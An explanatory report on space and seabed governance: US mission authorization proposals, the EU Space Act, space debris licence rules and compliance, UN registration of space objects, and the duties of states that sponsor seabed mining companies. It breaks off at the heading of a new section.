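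The US government has known about the gap for more than a decade. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) traces the failed attempts to close it. A 2015 law required the Obama administration to produce a plan, and the administration chose the Department of Transportation for the job. Congressional Republicans preferred Commerce, and a bill to give it the job almost passed in 2018 but failed at the last minute for unrelated reasons. In 2023 the Biden administration sent Congress its own proposal just as a House committee was about to take up a very different bill, and the effort stalled again. Both departments wanted the job, and politicians also disagreed about how much to regulate.

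In August 2025 President Trump issued an executive order on the matter without waiting for Congress. *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* (Federal Register, 2025) gave the Secretary of Commerce 150 days to propose a way to authorize missions that fall under Article VI but that existing rules do not clearly govern. Its stated goal was to speed up authorization to support American competitiveness. The order excludes human spaceflight from this task, which is a little odd because the resulting proposal lists inhabited stations among the missions it would cover.

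### A certificate without legal force

The US Commerce Department circulated a draft of its certification proposal in December 2025 and published a fuller version in March 2026. A company would apply for a "Space Commerce Certification" for each mission, free of charge, and the Office of Space Commerce would decide within 120 days, or 180 if departments disagreed. Approval would be the default. Commerce could refuse only if the applicant seemed unlikely to keep its commitments, or if the mission threatened national security, safety, foreign relations or international obligations in a way that conditions on the approval could not fix. A department that objected would have to show that the risk was specific and compelling and that no less restrictive measure would address it.

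Those grounds for refusal do not include harm to science, which matters for cases like the orbital mirror. Valerie Foushee (2026), in *Ranking Member Foushee's Opening Statement at Hearing on Space Commerce's Mission Authorization*, raised the interference that large constellations cause to astronomy. An agency that wanted to protect telescopes would have to present the problem as one of safety or foreign relations. Foushee's other example, a private craft contaminating Mars, fits the list better because the Outer Space Treaty itself restricts harmful contamination.

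Supervision after approval would be "light-touch", with periodic attestations and limited reporting. Officials would look more closely if the mission changed, credible signs of non-compliance appeared, or new security or safety concerns arose. They could also revoke the certificate. But the scheme is voluntary, and the Office of Space Commerce's *Call For Interest* (2026), which opened a pilot phase in August, states that a pilot certificate has "no direct legal effect" on its own. A company would therefore lose nothing if its certificate were revoked, unless another regulator had relied on it.

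The March proposal suggests that the FCC could give the certificate force by waiving its own debris rules for a certified mission and making the radio licence conditional on keeping the certificate. Since nearly every spacecraft needs a radio, a breach would then put the whole mission at risk. However, the FCC and the FAA can decline, and companies do not have to apply for a certificate. Commerce says only that it may work with other agencies to "maintain insight" into missions outside the scheme. That does not seem to amount to authorization under Article VI.

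Lawyers and analysts have other doubts about the certification process. Mondaq's *Cleared for Launch* points out that it appears to bypass the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to consult the public before adopting rules. Commerce answers that a voluntary scheme may not need rulemaking. That is plausible, but the scheme will look less voluntary the more the FCC and FAA rely on its certificates. Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warns that the certification may increase uncertainty for companies instead of reducing it.

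Funding is another problem. Lofgren told the July hearing that the administration had requested $11 million for the Office of Space Commerce in 2027, an 80% cut, and no money to continue its new system for tracking satellites and warning of collisions. An office on that budget could probably process applications, but it would find it harder to check what certified companies then do in orbit.

By November 2026 the Office of Space Commerce had picked four companies for the pilot and published a draft application form, according to its *Space Commerce Certification*. Congress has still not authorized any agency to license these missions.

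### The EU Space Act

When the European Commission proposed the EU Space Act in June 2025, thirteen member states had their own space laws, and a company working across borders could face several sets of requirements. The Act would leave licensing with national authorities but give them common rules on safety, cybersecurity and environmental sustainability, and a licence from one member state would be valid in the others. Hobe had called for much the same, arguing that aviation owes its safety to standardized licences.

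The Act would also cover companies that no European state licenses. *EU Space Act Faces Legal Questions, U.S. Pushback*, in The Journal of Space Commerce, explains that anyone selling satellite data or services in the EU would have to join a Union register and hold a certificate, a process that would take up to 12 months. The EU would rely on its power over its own market, a basis for regulation that the Outer Space Treaty does not mention. An American operator licensed by the US government would therefore also answer to the EU for its sales there.

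In comments sent to the Commission on 4 November 2025, the US government complained of unacceptable burdens on American companies. It objected particularly to the stricter duties for constellations of 1,000 satellites or more, a size only SpaceX's Starlink had reached when the Commission made its proposal. The Commission can reply that a larger fleet poses a larger collision risk whoever owns it. American companies also worry about the May 2026 text. The Journal of Space Commerce reports that this text would not automatically treat a US authorization as equivalent and would not exempt existing contracts.

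European companies object mostly to the cost, which is hardest on small firms that have to test their cybersecurity and calculate a mission's environmental footprint. Parliament's industry committee proposed exempting small and medium-sized firms from the footprint rules. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU 'Space Act' as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026) reports that the committee also wants decisions recognizing another country's rules to last only four years, with a possible one-year extension, and to depend on that country opening its market to European operators. The committee adopted its position in November 2026 by 72 votes to one.

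The member states are much further from agreement. In May they were still divided over the Act's scope, its governance and its treatment of satellites with both civilian and military uses, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026). The space commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, argued that these satellites should meet the same technical rules as any others because they can also collide and create debris. Agence Europe's *Member States note progress on Space Act* reports that he hoped for a deal in the second half of 2026. In December the governments rejected a third rewrite of the text, according to SatNews' *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026). For now, European operators remain under their separate national laws.

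## How did voluntary space debris guidelines become binding on operators?

The UN space treaties do not mention space debris, meaning the dead satellites, used rocket stages and fragments that circle the Earth. But a company that applies for a satellite licence in the United States, Britain, France or Japan has to explain how it will get rid of the satellite after use. Regulators took most of their debris conditions from non-binding guidelines that space agencies had written for themselves.

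### From guidelines to licence conditions

In 1978 the NASA scientist Donald Kessler warned that collisions in orbit could create fragments that cause further collisions, until spaceflight becomes too dangerous. Space agencies began to share their research, and in 1993 those of the United States, Europe, Japan and Russia founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC). Nine more agencies have joined, including China's and India's. The IADC published its guidelines in 2002 and presented them to the UN's committee on outer space, according to the European Space Agency's annual Space Environment Report (ESA, 2026).

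The UN committee adopted a shorter version in 2007. It recommends that states limit how long dead objects stay in low orbit, but it gives no number of years and is expressly not legally binding. The International Organization for Standardization then turned the guidelines into engineering requirements, ISO 24113, which customers can put in contracts and regulators can cite.

The best-known limit came from NASA, which proposed in the 1990s that satellites should leave low orbit within 25 years of finishing their work. According to the FCC's *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2022), NASA was trying to limit debris without making operators carry too much extra fuel. The IADC adopted the 25-year limit, and the US government adopted it for its own missions. In 2004 the FCC began requiring a disposal plan from every satellite applicant. Its rules did not mention 25 years, but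 its staff applied that limit when deciding applications. France wrote the limit into technical regulations under its space law in 2011.

Once a disposal plan is part of a licence, an operator that ignores it breaks national law, even if the guideline behind the plan is voluntary.

### Why not a treaty?

Governments that accepted these rules for their companies have shown little interest in a debris treaty. Sandler attributes this to the number of states that would have to agree. The Outer Space Treaty has more than 110 parties, and some would want concessions on arms control or lunar mining in return for a deal on debris.

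A treaty could also restrict a government's own military satellites and give rival states grounds for complaint, whereas a licence condition binds only the applicant, and the regulator can waive or rewrite it. Governments' liability as launching states gave them a reason to impose some conditions anyway.

Many operators wanted rules too, since their satellites fly through the debris. SpaceX, Maxar and Iridium told the FCC that satellites should leave low orbit within five years instead of 25. The FCC also applied its five-year limit to foreign operators that serve the American market, so a company can't avoid it by getting its licence elsewhere and selling to Americans.

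### What operators have to do

Passivation means removing the energy left in a satellite or rocket stage, by venting its fuel and discharging its batteries, so that it can't explode later. ESA attributes 43% of the break-ups of the past ten years to propulsion systems, 8% to electrical faults and about 1% to collisions. Passivation is hard to supervise because, from the ground, a satellite venting its fuel can look like one making an ordinary manoeuvre.

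How operators dispose of a satellite depends on its orbit. Below 2,000 kilometres, a little air slows the satellite until it falls and mostly burns up. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator at about 35,800 kilometres, meet no air, so their operators have to save enough fuel to raise them into a "graveyard" orbit. That orbit must be at least 235 kilometres higher, plus an extra distance to allow for the pressure of sunlight.

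The difference between the two limits for low orbit is clearest at 650 kilometres. Darren McKnight of the satellite-tracking company LeoLabs told the FCC that satellites below roughly this height comply with the 25-year limit without doing anything. Suppose a 200-kilogram satellite finishes its work at 650 kilometres in 2030.

| | 25-year limit | Five-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Latest date to re-enter | 2055 | 2035 |
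| Orbits without control | Up to about 135,000 | Up to about 27,000 |
| What the operator must do | Probably nothing | Lower the satellite to about 500 km |
| Fuel needed | None | Roughly 7 kg |

The height and fuel figures in the last column are approximate, because a satellite's lifetime depends on its shape and weight and on solar activity, which expands the upper atmosphere. A satellite with no engine could not meet the five-year limit from 650 kilometres and would need a launch to a lower orbit. NASA raised this problem for its small research satellites, which often share a rocket with larger ones.

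### Was the shorter limit worth it?

NASA's debris office had calculated that a five-year limit would reduce debris by only 10% over 200 years, which it called "not a statistically significant benefit". Several companies cited this figure to defend the 25-year limit. McKnight replied that the calculation covered all of low orbit over two centuries and so gave little weight to debris below about 800 kilometres, which falls out of orbit within decades. Most companies operate at those heights, where a collision can still scatter fragments too small to track but large enough to disable a satellite.

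Astroscale added that operators had designed their missions around the 25-year limit, which helped crowd the orbits near 600 to 650 kilometres. Astroscale sells debris removal and stood to gain from stricter rules, but its argument is sound. NASA was estimating the long-term growth of debris, while the companies were worried about how often they would have to dodge dead satellites over the next ten years.

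The FCC sided with the critics and adopted the five-year limit in September 2022. The five years start when a satellite can no longer avoid collisions or, if it never could, when its main mission ends. Satellites already in orbit are exempt, and operators with existing licences had two years to adapt. The FCC refused to exempt satellites that fail, but their operators can ask for a waiver. It warned that it would not grant waivers liberally, but promised to consider scientific missions separately.

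### The DISH settlement

The FCC's first penalty over space debris concerned EchoStar-7, a geostationary television satellite that DISH launched in 2002. DISH's licence included a plan to raise the satellite by 300 kilometres at the end of its life. In February 2022, three months before the planned manoeuvre, DISH found that the satellite had very little fuel left. According to the FCC, it reached only about 122 kilometres above the geostationary orbit. That left it inside the zone that the IADC guidelines are meant to keep clear, which extends 200 kilometres above that orbit.

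DISH admitted the violation in October 2023 and paid $150,000. In Advanced Television's *FCC fines Dish's EchoStar over satellite debris* (2023), the company said that the satellite was old enough to be exempt from the FCC's minimum height for disposal orbits, and that the agency had not found the satellite dangerous. Both points may be correct, but DISH had promised 300 kilometres in its own plan, and the licence made that promise enforceable.

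The $150,000 penalty is a very small deterrent, though the FCC's enforcement chief called the settlement a breakthrough. DISH reported about $200 million in profit for one quarter that year, so the penalty came to less than two hours' profit. Climbing the missing 178 kilometres would have taken about as much fuel as a geostationary satellite uses to hold its position for six or seven weeks, and a large television satellite can earn far more than $150,000 in that time. DISH seems to have misjudged its fuel, but an operator that deliberately kept a satellite working too long could easily profit from doing so.

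Other penalties that American officials have described to the UN are similar in size. Slides published by UNOOSA, the UN's space office, list a $100,000 penalty in a licensing case about a small satellite called HSAT-1. Swarm's larger settlement was for an unauthorized launch, not for debris.

The FCC could threaten to withhold future licences, which would be a stronger threat than a fine because an operator with a fleet will need more of them. McKnight proposed acting on such a threat by halting the launches of operators that leave too much debris behind and do not correct the problem within 90 days. In 2020 the FCC also sought comments on a bond that an operator would lose if it failed to dispose of its satellite. Either measure would probably deter operators better than fines of this size, but the 2022 order included neither.

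### Who complies?

ESA estimates compliance by tracking objects after their missions end. The figures below cover payloads (mostly satellites) that ended their missions in low Earth orbit from 2020 to 2024, excluding human spaceflight.

| Payload mass | Met the 25-year limit | Met the five-year limit | Moved from an orbit that broke the 25-year limit to one that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99% | 92% | None |
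| 10–100 kg | 88% | 67% | 0.4% |
| 100–1,000 kg | 92% | 88% | 0.7% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 57% | 40% | 6%, plus 9% that made a controlled re-entry |

Constellations, large groups of satellites working as one system, account for most of the 100–1,000 kg class. Almost 90% of constellation satellites work in orbits low enough to meet the 25-year limit without any manoeuvre. The heaviest satellites do worst. Operators left 39% of them in orbits that broke the limit and did not try to move them.

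Payloads that must move to reach a compliant orbit have succeeded much less consistently. Over the past decade, the share that succeeded ranged from 5% to 85%, with a rising trend. For rocket stages that must move, the success rate has ranged from 45% to 90% in the 2020s. The share of stages that operators steer to a controlled re-entry rose from 10% to over 65% in a decade. In 2024, controlled re-entries outnumbered uncontrolled ones for the first time, according to ESA (2025).

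All these numbers are estimates. ESA has to infer when a satellite without an engine stopped working, and its figures do not cover passivation.

### How much credit does licensing deserve?

Most of the good results for satellites come from operators' choice of orbit. Josses and Sanchez Ortiz (2026) remark in *Zero Debris Introduction*, a presentation for ESA, that the most popular orbits meet the 25-year limit "by selection". Low orbits also have commercial advantages, such as a shorter signal delay. SpaceX's early plans put Starlink above 1,100 kilometres, but the company later asked the FCC to let it fly at around 550.

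Constellation owners also have their own reasons to remove old satellites, since a dead one endangers the rest of the fleet. In the 100–1,000 kg class, operators disposed of 51% of satellites from orbits that already met the 25-year limit. Some operators may have been keeping promises in their licences, which can be stricter than the general rule. Their motives can't be determined from tracking data.

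Rocket stages are better evidence that practice can improve without a licensing rule. The FAA's *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages* (2023) proposed that commercial launch companies remove their upper stages from orbit within 25 years. SpaceX, Blue Origin and other companies objected to the cost and questioned the agency's authority, according to Gizmodo's *Rocket Companies Win as Feds Retreat on Orbital Debris Crackdown*. The FAA withdrew the proposal in January 2026. In its notice, also titled *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages* (2026), the agency promised to study the cost and its authority further. Controlled re-entries rose sharply in the same years, and ESA links part of the rise to launches for large constellations.

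Still, licensing probably had more influence than the disposal figures suggest. If Astroscale is right that companies designed missions around the 25-year limit, some compliance that looks natural began as a response to the rule. Regulators can influence a satellite's orbit much more easily before launch than after the satellite stops working. Most likely, licensing set a minimum and constellation owners exceeded it for their own reasons.

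### Where licence conditions stop working

Agencies had agreed on the technical content before regulators adopted it, and regulators already had the power to refuse a licence. Companies also shared an interest in keeping orbits usable. The method works less well when one of these conditions is missing. SpaceX supported the five-year limit for satellites but opposed the FAA's much looser limit for rocket stages, and the FAA was unsure it had the power to impose one.

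Regulators and space agencies also agree less than they did on what to require. The IADC's maximum is still 25 years, while the FCC and ESA have moved to five, though ESA's limit binds only its own projects. The EU Space Act would reduce these differences within Europe if it passed. Elsewhere each state decides for itself, and officials at several space agencies told Sandler they weigh the costs and benefits before following UN guidelines.

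A regulator can also loosen or tighten its conditions quickly. In its order *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), the FCC presumes that an application that follows the rules should succeed, and lets a company get a conditional licence before finishing its debris plan. The company still can't launch until the FCC approves the plan (Perry and Goel, *Ground Control to Major Reform*, 2026). The order also tightens supervision by requiring all licensed operators to share data on their satellites' positions.

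Governments' own missions mostly fall outside the licensing system. The FCC does not license satellites that the Defense Department owns, according to Breaking Defense's *FCC approves satellite spectrum license streamlining* (2026). China destroyed its weather satellite Fengyun-1C in a missile test in January 2007, when its space agency belonged to the IADC. Satellites still pass close to the fragments. Russia carried out a similar test in 2021.

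Licence conditions also cannot remove objects already in orbit. ESA expects collisions among these objects to keep adding debris in low orbit even if all launches stop. If current launch and disposal trends continue, ESA projects that the risk in 200 years will be four times the level it treats as a first target for sustainability.

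## Do states register the space objects they answer for?

States have a public register for identifying which governments answer for a satellite. Radar can show that two satellites have collided, but it can't identify those governments. In 1961, the UN General Assembly asked governments to start reporting their launches, in resolution 1721 B. The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, made reporting compulsory for the states that joined it.

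### What a state has to report

Under the United Nations' *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, a launching state must enter each object that reaches orbit in a national register. It must then send the UN Secretary-General the name of the launching state or states, a designator or registration number, the date and place of launch, and the object's general function. It must also report how long one orbit takes, the orbit's angle to the equator, and its highest and lowest points. UNOOSA keeps the international register, which must be open to everyone.

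The Convention requires states to send the information "as soon as practicable" but sets no deadline. Officials from 46 countries and the European Space Agency took part in UNOOSA's *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), and their readings of the phrase ranged from days to years. In *Critical issues related to registration of space objects*, Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell (2018) argue that the wording reflects the communications of the 1970s and should now mean hours or days. That is reasonable as policy, but without a deadline nobody can say exactly when a slow state breaches the treaty.

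UNOOSA checks that a submission comes through official channels and does not conflict with another state's, but it has no power to investigate whether the contents are true. It seems to have recorded the satellite North Korea launched in December 2012 without inquiry, although other states could argue that the launch violated Security Council resolutions. Jakhu and colleagues see no problem with this, since the satellite was in orbit and registering it did not make the launch lawful.

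### Jurisdiction and control

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers an object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it and over anyone on board. The International Institute of Space Law (IISL) compares this with ships and aircraft, where the law of the country of registration applies on board. On a crewed craft, registration could determine whose criminal law covers an assault. For an ordinary satellite, it mainly determines which state has legal authority over the hardware, and probably whose consent another country would need before removing it.

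Only a launching state can register a space object, and if there are several launching states, they have to agree on which one will register it. A launching state that lets another register the object gives up authority over it but remains liable for any damage it causes.

### How complete is the register?

UNOOSA's *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2025) reports that about 19,928 of the 21,750 functional objects launched have been registered, or 91.6%, which leaves roughly 1,800 unregistered. On UNOOSA's website, the *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space* put the share lower, at about 88% in July 2025 and 85% by February 2026. UNOOSA does not explain why its figures differ, and the counts may cover different objects.

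Jakhu, Jasani and Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who keeps his own catalogue of satellites, checked the register by comparing the UN documents with a list of payloads. They assembled the list from American tracking data, published information and astronomical observations, and ended it at 2014 so that late registrations would not count as missing. McDowell's *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations* later extended the count by two years.

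| Launches up to | Who counted | Launched | Registered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2014 | Independent | 7,113 | 6,728 | 94.6% |
| End of 2016 | Independent | 7,575 | 7,106 | 93.8% |
| November 2023 | UN | Almost 17,000 | 15,550 | About 92% |
| September 2025 | UN | About 21,750 | About 19,928 | 91.6% |
| February 2026 | UN | Not stated | Not stated | About 85% |

Late registration probably explains much of the recent fall. *Satellite statistics*, McDowell's running count on Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 4,526 payloads for 2025, 3,720 of them American. UNOOSA (2026) reported a record 2,636 registrations in 2025, nearly 1,900 fewer than the number of payloads launched.

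UNOOSA registered one batch of Starlink satellites five months after launch. SpaceX launched the 28 satellites from Florida on 2 May 2025, the United States reported them on 29 September, and UNOOSA entered them in the register on 3 October. The document with their details, the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects* (2025), is dated 23 December, and UNOOSA still listed it as in process two months later.

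Five months is quick by past standards. Jakhu and colleagues found that registration usually took one to two years, and that about 140 satellites had waited ten years or more. But at the current rate of 3,720 payloads a year, even a five-month delay leaves about 1,550 American satellites unregistered at any time (3,720 × 5/12), or 6% of the roughly 25,000 payloads launched by the end of 2025. Large constellations can therefore lower the registered share even if the United States eventually registers every satellite in them.

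### What is missing, and why

The most detailed breakdown of unregistered payloads dates from 2017. Leaving out launches from 2014, Jakhu and colleagues found 326. American owners had 114 of them, Chinese owners 34, and Russian or Soviet owners 27. The study's table of likely reasons for non-registration covers 323 of the 326.

| Likely reason | Payloads |
|---|---|
| The launching state thought the object did not need registering | 71 |
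| Oversight | 71 |
| The state had not yet registered anything | 55 |
| Confusion or disagreement over who should register | 51 |
| The state had sent no recent submissions | 36 |
| The state registered some objects but not others, for no known reason | 22 |
| Probably deliberate | 17 |

Some objects went unregistered through oversight. A Soviet document covering July and August 1970 seems to have gone missing, which would explain 11 unregistered satellites, and the United States forgot to register any of the eight payloads from its September 2013 launches.

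Registration gaps are harder to fix when states share a launch. France launched the satellite Protostar 1 in 2008 for the American subsidiary of a Bermuda company, and none of the governments concerned registered it. Zarya, the first module of the International Space Station, belongs to the United States, but Russia built and launched it. Russia noted that Zarya was under American registration, but the United States left it out of its documents.

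Foreign-owned payloads can easily go unregistered. The United States registers its own rocket stages without mentioning the foreign satellites they carried, while Russia lists such satellites in footnotes, which other states do not generally treat as registration. Several officials told UNOOSA that they had not registered an object because they expected another state to do so.

Some satellites of international organizations have also gone unregistered. The United States registered the satellites of INTELSAT, an intergovernmental communications organization based there, until 1981. It then stopped, apparently because it considered the organization responsible. INTELSAT never accepted the Convention, and in 2017 the register still lacked 28 of its satellites.

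### Satellites that change hands in orbit

Suppose Canada had registered the satellite that the Brazilian company later bought in orbit. Brazil was never a launching state, so on a strict reading of the Convention it cannot register the satellite, even though it now has to supervise the company. Canada would keep jurisdiction over the satellite, although the operator would no longer have to answer to Canadian officials.

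In 2002, Arianespace launched two satellites, NSS-6 and NSS-7, from French territory, and a Dutch company, New Skies Satellites, took delivery of them in orbit. The Dutch government accepted responsibility for their operation under Article VI but denied that it had to register them. Several years later it listed them in its national register, while noting that they were not registered with the UN.

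Jakhu and colleagues reply that New Skies had bought the launch as well as the satellites, and had called the satellites its own in press releases. If a company's purchase of a launch counts as its state's, the Netherlands would be a launching state whatever the contract said about delivery. Under the Dutch position, whether two working satellites had a state of registry depended on a delivery clause.

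Other transfers have gone smoothly. When Hong Kong returned to China in 1997, Britain removed three satellites from its register and China added them to its own. China was already a launching state for all three, so the Convention allowed the change.

Governments now follow different rules for satellite sales. In UNOOSA's interviews, some said they register whatever their companies control, and one described control as having "their hands on the joystick". Others refuse to register an object unless they are a launching state. One government requires a letter from the seller promising that the buyer's state will register the satellite, while another had been surprised to learn of a transfer. The United States told the UN in its 2025 submission that it is "not necessarily a launching State" for everything it registers. Registering objects without claiming to be a launching state fills gaps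 in the register and avoids conceding liability, but it is hard to reconcile with the Convention's definition of a state of registry.

### Secrecy

States seldom leave an object off the register permanently because of military secrecy, and more often register it with very little detail. The United States described a reconnaissance satellite it launched in 2013 as engaged in practical applications "such as weather or communications". Russia says only that its military satellites carry out tasks for the Ministry of Defence. France has been more open and registered its Elisa satellites as listening devices.

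The X-37B, an uncrewed American military spaceplane, is a more serious case. It released three small satellites during a flight that lasted from September 2017 to October 2019. According to the Secure World Foundation's *X-37B Orbital Test Vehicle* (2024), the US military kept the satellites out of its public catalogue until the plane had landed and they had fallen from orbit. The United States registered them in 2020. *Was the X-37B/OTV mission 5 illegal under international law?* (McDowell, 2020), written before the military identified the satellites, called the secret release an apparently unprecedented violation of the Convention. Registering the satellites after they had gone did not help anyone who might have had to avoid them, though a lawyer could answer that delays of a year or two are common and the Convention sets no deadline.

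### The 2007 resolution

The UN General Assembly's *Recommendations on enhancing the practice of States and international intergovernmental organizations* (2008), adopted in December 2007 as resolution 62/101, address most of the problems except secrecy. After a shared launch, the state responsible under Article VI for operating a satellite should register it. If the states have no prior agreement, the one that hosted the launch should contact the others. If supervision of a satellite changes while it is in orbit, the state of registry could report the date and the new owner. The resolution also recommends standard units and reports on satellites that stop working. The recommendations are not binding, and the preamble rules out treating the resolution as an authoritative interpretation of the Convention.

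States have adopted the easier parts of registration practice. More than two thirds of the registering states in the 2023 study used UNOOSA's standard form. But fewer than a third of the Convention's parties in the study reported re-entries, which the Convention requires, though some had none to report. Some launch companies now ask which state will register a satellite before they agree to launch it. This is probably the most useful change, because customers have a strong reason to settle the question before launch but very little afterwards.

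The resolution's effect on the share of space objects registered is hard to measure. Lala (2008), in *Registration of geostationary satellites by the United Nations*, found about 15% of geostationary satellites unregistered at the end of 2007 and expected the resolution to help, but the later counts cover all orbits, so they can't be compared directly with that figure. Masson-Zwaan and Martinez, in *The need to improve registration practices*, want states to make registration a condition of market access, as the FCC has done with compliance with its five-year disposal limit.

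### How useful is the register?

States have registered roughly nine in ten space objects, which is a good record for a treaty with no inspectors and no way to punish a state for leaving an object off. But registration takes little effort and reveals little that rivals could not find by radar, and some companies welcome the publicity. The record is therefore weak evidence that states would comply as well with a more demanding duty.

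The register is a poor guide to what is in orbit. The entry for Starlink-33911, one of the satellites from May 2025, gives its function only as the letter C. The orbit listed is from the end of that month, when the satellite was about 75 kilometres below most of its batch and probably still climbing. Operators need current tracking data to avoid collisions.

The 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and the dead Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 shows the difference. Less than two hours beforehand, a forecast on the orbital-data website CelesTrak put their closest approach at 584 metres, according to the site's *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision* (2009). Iridium 33 went silent at the predicted time, and the American tracking network then found two clouds of debris. The United States had never registered Iridium 33, apparently through an oversight after it launched on a foreign rocket, but trackers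 identified it anyway. The Convention's drafters anticipated such cases and, in Article VI, asked states with tracking equipment to help identify an object when the register is not enough.

The register is most valuable for showing that a government accepts jurisdiction over an object, which tracking cannot show. It works well for a satellite with one obvious home state. It is least reliable after shared launches and sales in orbit, when other governments have the most reason to ask which state has jurisdiction.

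## What does a state owe when it sponsors a seabed mining company?

In April 2008 two companies applied to the ISA to explore the Pacific seabed for polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, manganese, copper and cobalt. Nauru sponsored one, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsored the other. Freestone (2011), in *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, gives Nauru's land area as 21 square kilometres, its population as under 10,000 and its GDP as $34 million. NORI wanted to explore 74,830 square kilometres, more than 3,500 times Nauru's land area.

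NORI was a Nauruan company mainly on paper. When it applied, it was a subsidiary of Nautilus Minerals, which was listed in Toronto and London, according to Poisel's *Deep Seabed Mining*. Nauru's sponsorship gave NORI access to a reserved area. A company that applies for an ordinary site must offer the ISA two areas of similar value, and the ISA reserves one of them for itself or for developing states.

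Nauru then began to worry about what sponsorship could cost it. The two applicants asked the ISA to postpone their applications in 2009, and in March 2010 Nauru proposed that the ISA ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for advice. Nauru explained that it had sponsored NORI on the assumption that it could limit its own liability with a high degree of certainty. A government that allows a mine on land generally risks only what it already has, such as its own environment, but Nauru wrote that the sponsor of a seabed mine could "potentially face losing more than it actually has".

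On 6 May 2010, the Council, the ISA's executive body, replaced Nauru's specific draft questions with three more general ones: what duties sponsoring states have, how far they are liable when a contractor breaks the rules, and what measures they must take. Twelve states sent written statements. The eleven judges of ITLOS's Seabed Disputes Chamber answered unanimously on 1 February 2011, in the Chamber's first ruling. The advisory opinion does not bind states, but interpreting Part XI of UNCLOS is the Chamber's exclusive function (paragraph 25), so a sponsor that ignores the opinion is likely to lose if a dispute later reaches the Chamber.

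### What a sponsor takes on

A contractor needs the sponsorship of the state whose nationality it holds. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, it needs that state's sponsorship too (paragraph 77). The Chamber did not define effective control, although the definition determines whether a company with a foreign parent also needs the parent's home country to sponsor it and share the obligations of sponsorship. No state has to sponsor a contractor (paragraph 78).

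Sponsors are responsible only for "activities in the Area". The Chamber said these include digging up the nodules, lifting them to the surface, separating them from water and waste, and dumping that waste at sea (paragraphs 94–97). It excluded shipping the minerals to port and extracting the metals on land. Freestone warns that the liability rules therefore do not cover some of the dangerous parts of the business. Anton, Makgill and Payne, who had represented the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) before the Chamber, point out in *Seabed Mining* (2011) that other articles of UNCLOS still oblige states to protect the whole marine environment. They are right about the wider duty, but after a spill on the way to port, a victim would have to rely on those general articles instead of the specific rules for sponsors.

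### The responsibility to ensure

The sponsor's main duty under Article 139(1) of UNCLOS is the "responsibility to ensure" compliance. Article 153(4) requires the sponsor to take all necessary measures. Annex III, Article 4(4) adds that the sponsor must do so within its own legal system, and is not liable for a contractor's failures if its laws and administrative measures were "reasonably appropriate".

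The Chamber found that "responsibility" in Article 139 of UNCLOS means "obligation", although international lawyers often use the word for the consequences of breaking a rule. It reached this reading after comparing the treaty's six official language versions (paragraphs 64–66). The Spanish text, for example, provides that states "will be obliged".

In paragraph 110, the Chamber classed this as an obligation of due diligence, which requires the sponsor to make its best possible efforts. A contractor that dumps waste at the wrong depth has broken its contract, but whether the sponsor has also broken UNCLOS depends on what its officials did beforehand.

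How much a sponsoring state must do depends on the risk. The Chamber considered prospecting generally less risky than exploration, and exploration less risky than commercial mining. It also thought that different minerals might call for different standards (paragraph 117). Reading the contractor's reports carefully may be enough while the company maps the seabed and takes samples. Once machines are collecting nodules continuously, the sponsor would probably need inspectors or independent measurements. The standard also changes over time, so a sponsor cannot settle its obligations for good when it signs the certificate of sponsorship.

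### Duties the sponsor owes directly

Sponsors also have duties of their own, whatever the contractor does. The Chamber called these direct obligations. Paragraph 122 lists six of the most important, three of which concern the environment.

One duty is to take precautions. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a non-binding statement of environmental principles, urges states not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The ISA's exploration rules had already made this binding on sponsors. The Chamber went further and held that precaution is part of due diligence even where those rules do not apply (paragraph 131). A sponsor therefore fails in its duty if it disregards plausible signs of danger because the evidence is incomplete. Evidence about the deep seabed is nearly always incomplete, so a sponsor that waited for proof of harm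 would seldom have to act.

Sponsors must also apply best environmental practices. The ISA's 2000 rules for nodules mentioned only the best technology available to the contractor, but its 2010 rules for sulphides, which are metal deposits around hot springs on the seabed, required best environmental practices. Anton and colleagues explain that the newer phrase covers the whole combination of controls and strategies, while the older one covered only equipment. The Chamber concluded that states had generally come to accept the higher standard, and read it into the nodule rules as well (paragraphs 136–137). A state that had accepted only the earlier wording might fairly object, since the ISA had not yet amended those rules.

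The third environmental duty is to make sure that the company submits the required environmental impact assessment with its application. Sponsors must also help the ISA set up monitoring that compares a mined zone with an unmined one (paragraph 143). The Chamber added that general international law requires an assessment too. It relied on the International Court of Justice's Pulp Mills judgment, which concerned harm across a border, and reasoned that the same logic could protect an area that belongs to no state (paragraphs 147–148). Pulp Mills did not specify what an assessment must contain, so the ISA's more detailed recommendations matter a good deal in practice.

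The remaining three duties are more administrative. The sponsor must help the ISA control mining. If a contractor has not guaranteed that it can pay for and carry out emergency orders, the sponsor must ensure that the contractor provides a guarantee or arrange help for the ISA. The sponsor must also let pollution victims claim compensation through its legal system.

The distinction between the two kinds of duty affects who pays. A sponsor with reasonable laws and good inspectors can escape liability for its contractor's misconduct, but not if it has broken a direct obligation (paragraph 207). In practice the two kinds of duty overlap somewhat, because the Chamber also treated compliance with the direct obligations as evidence of due diligence.

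### Why a contract with the company is not enough

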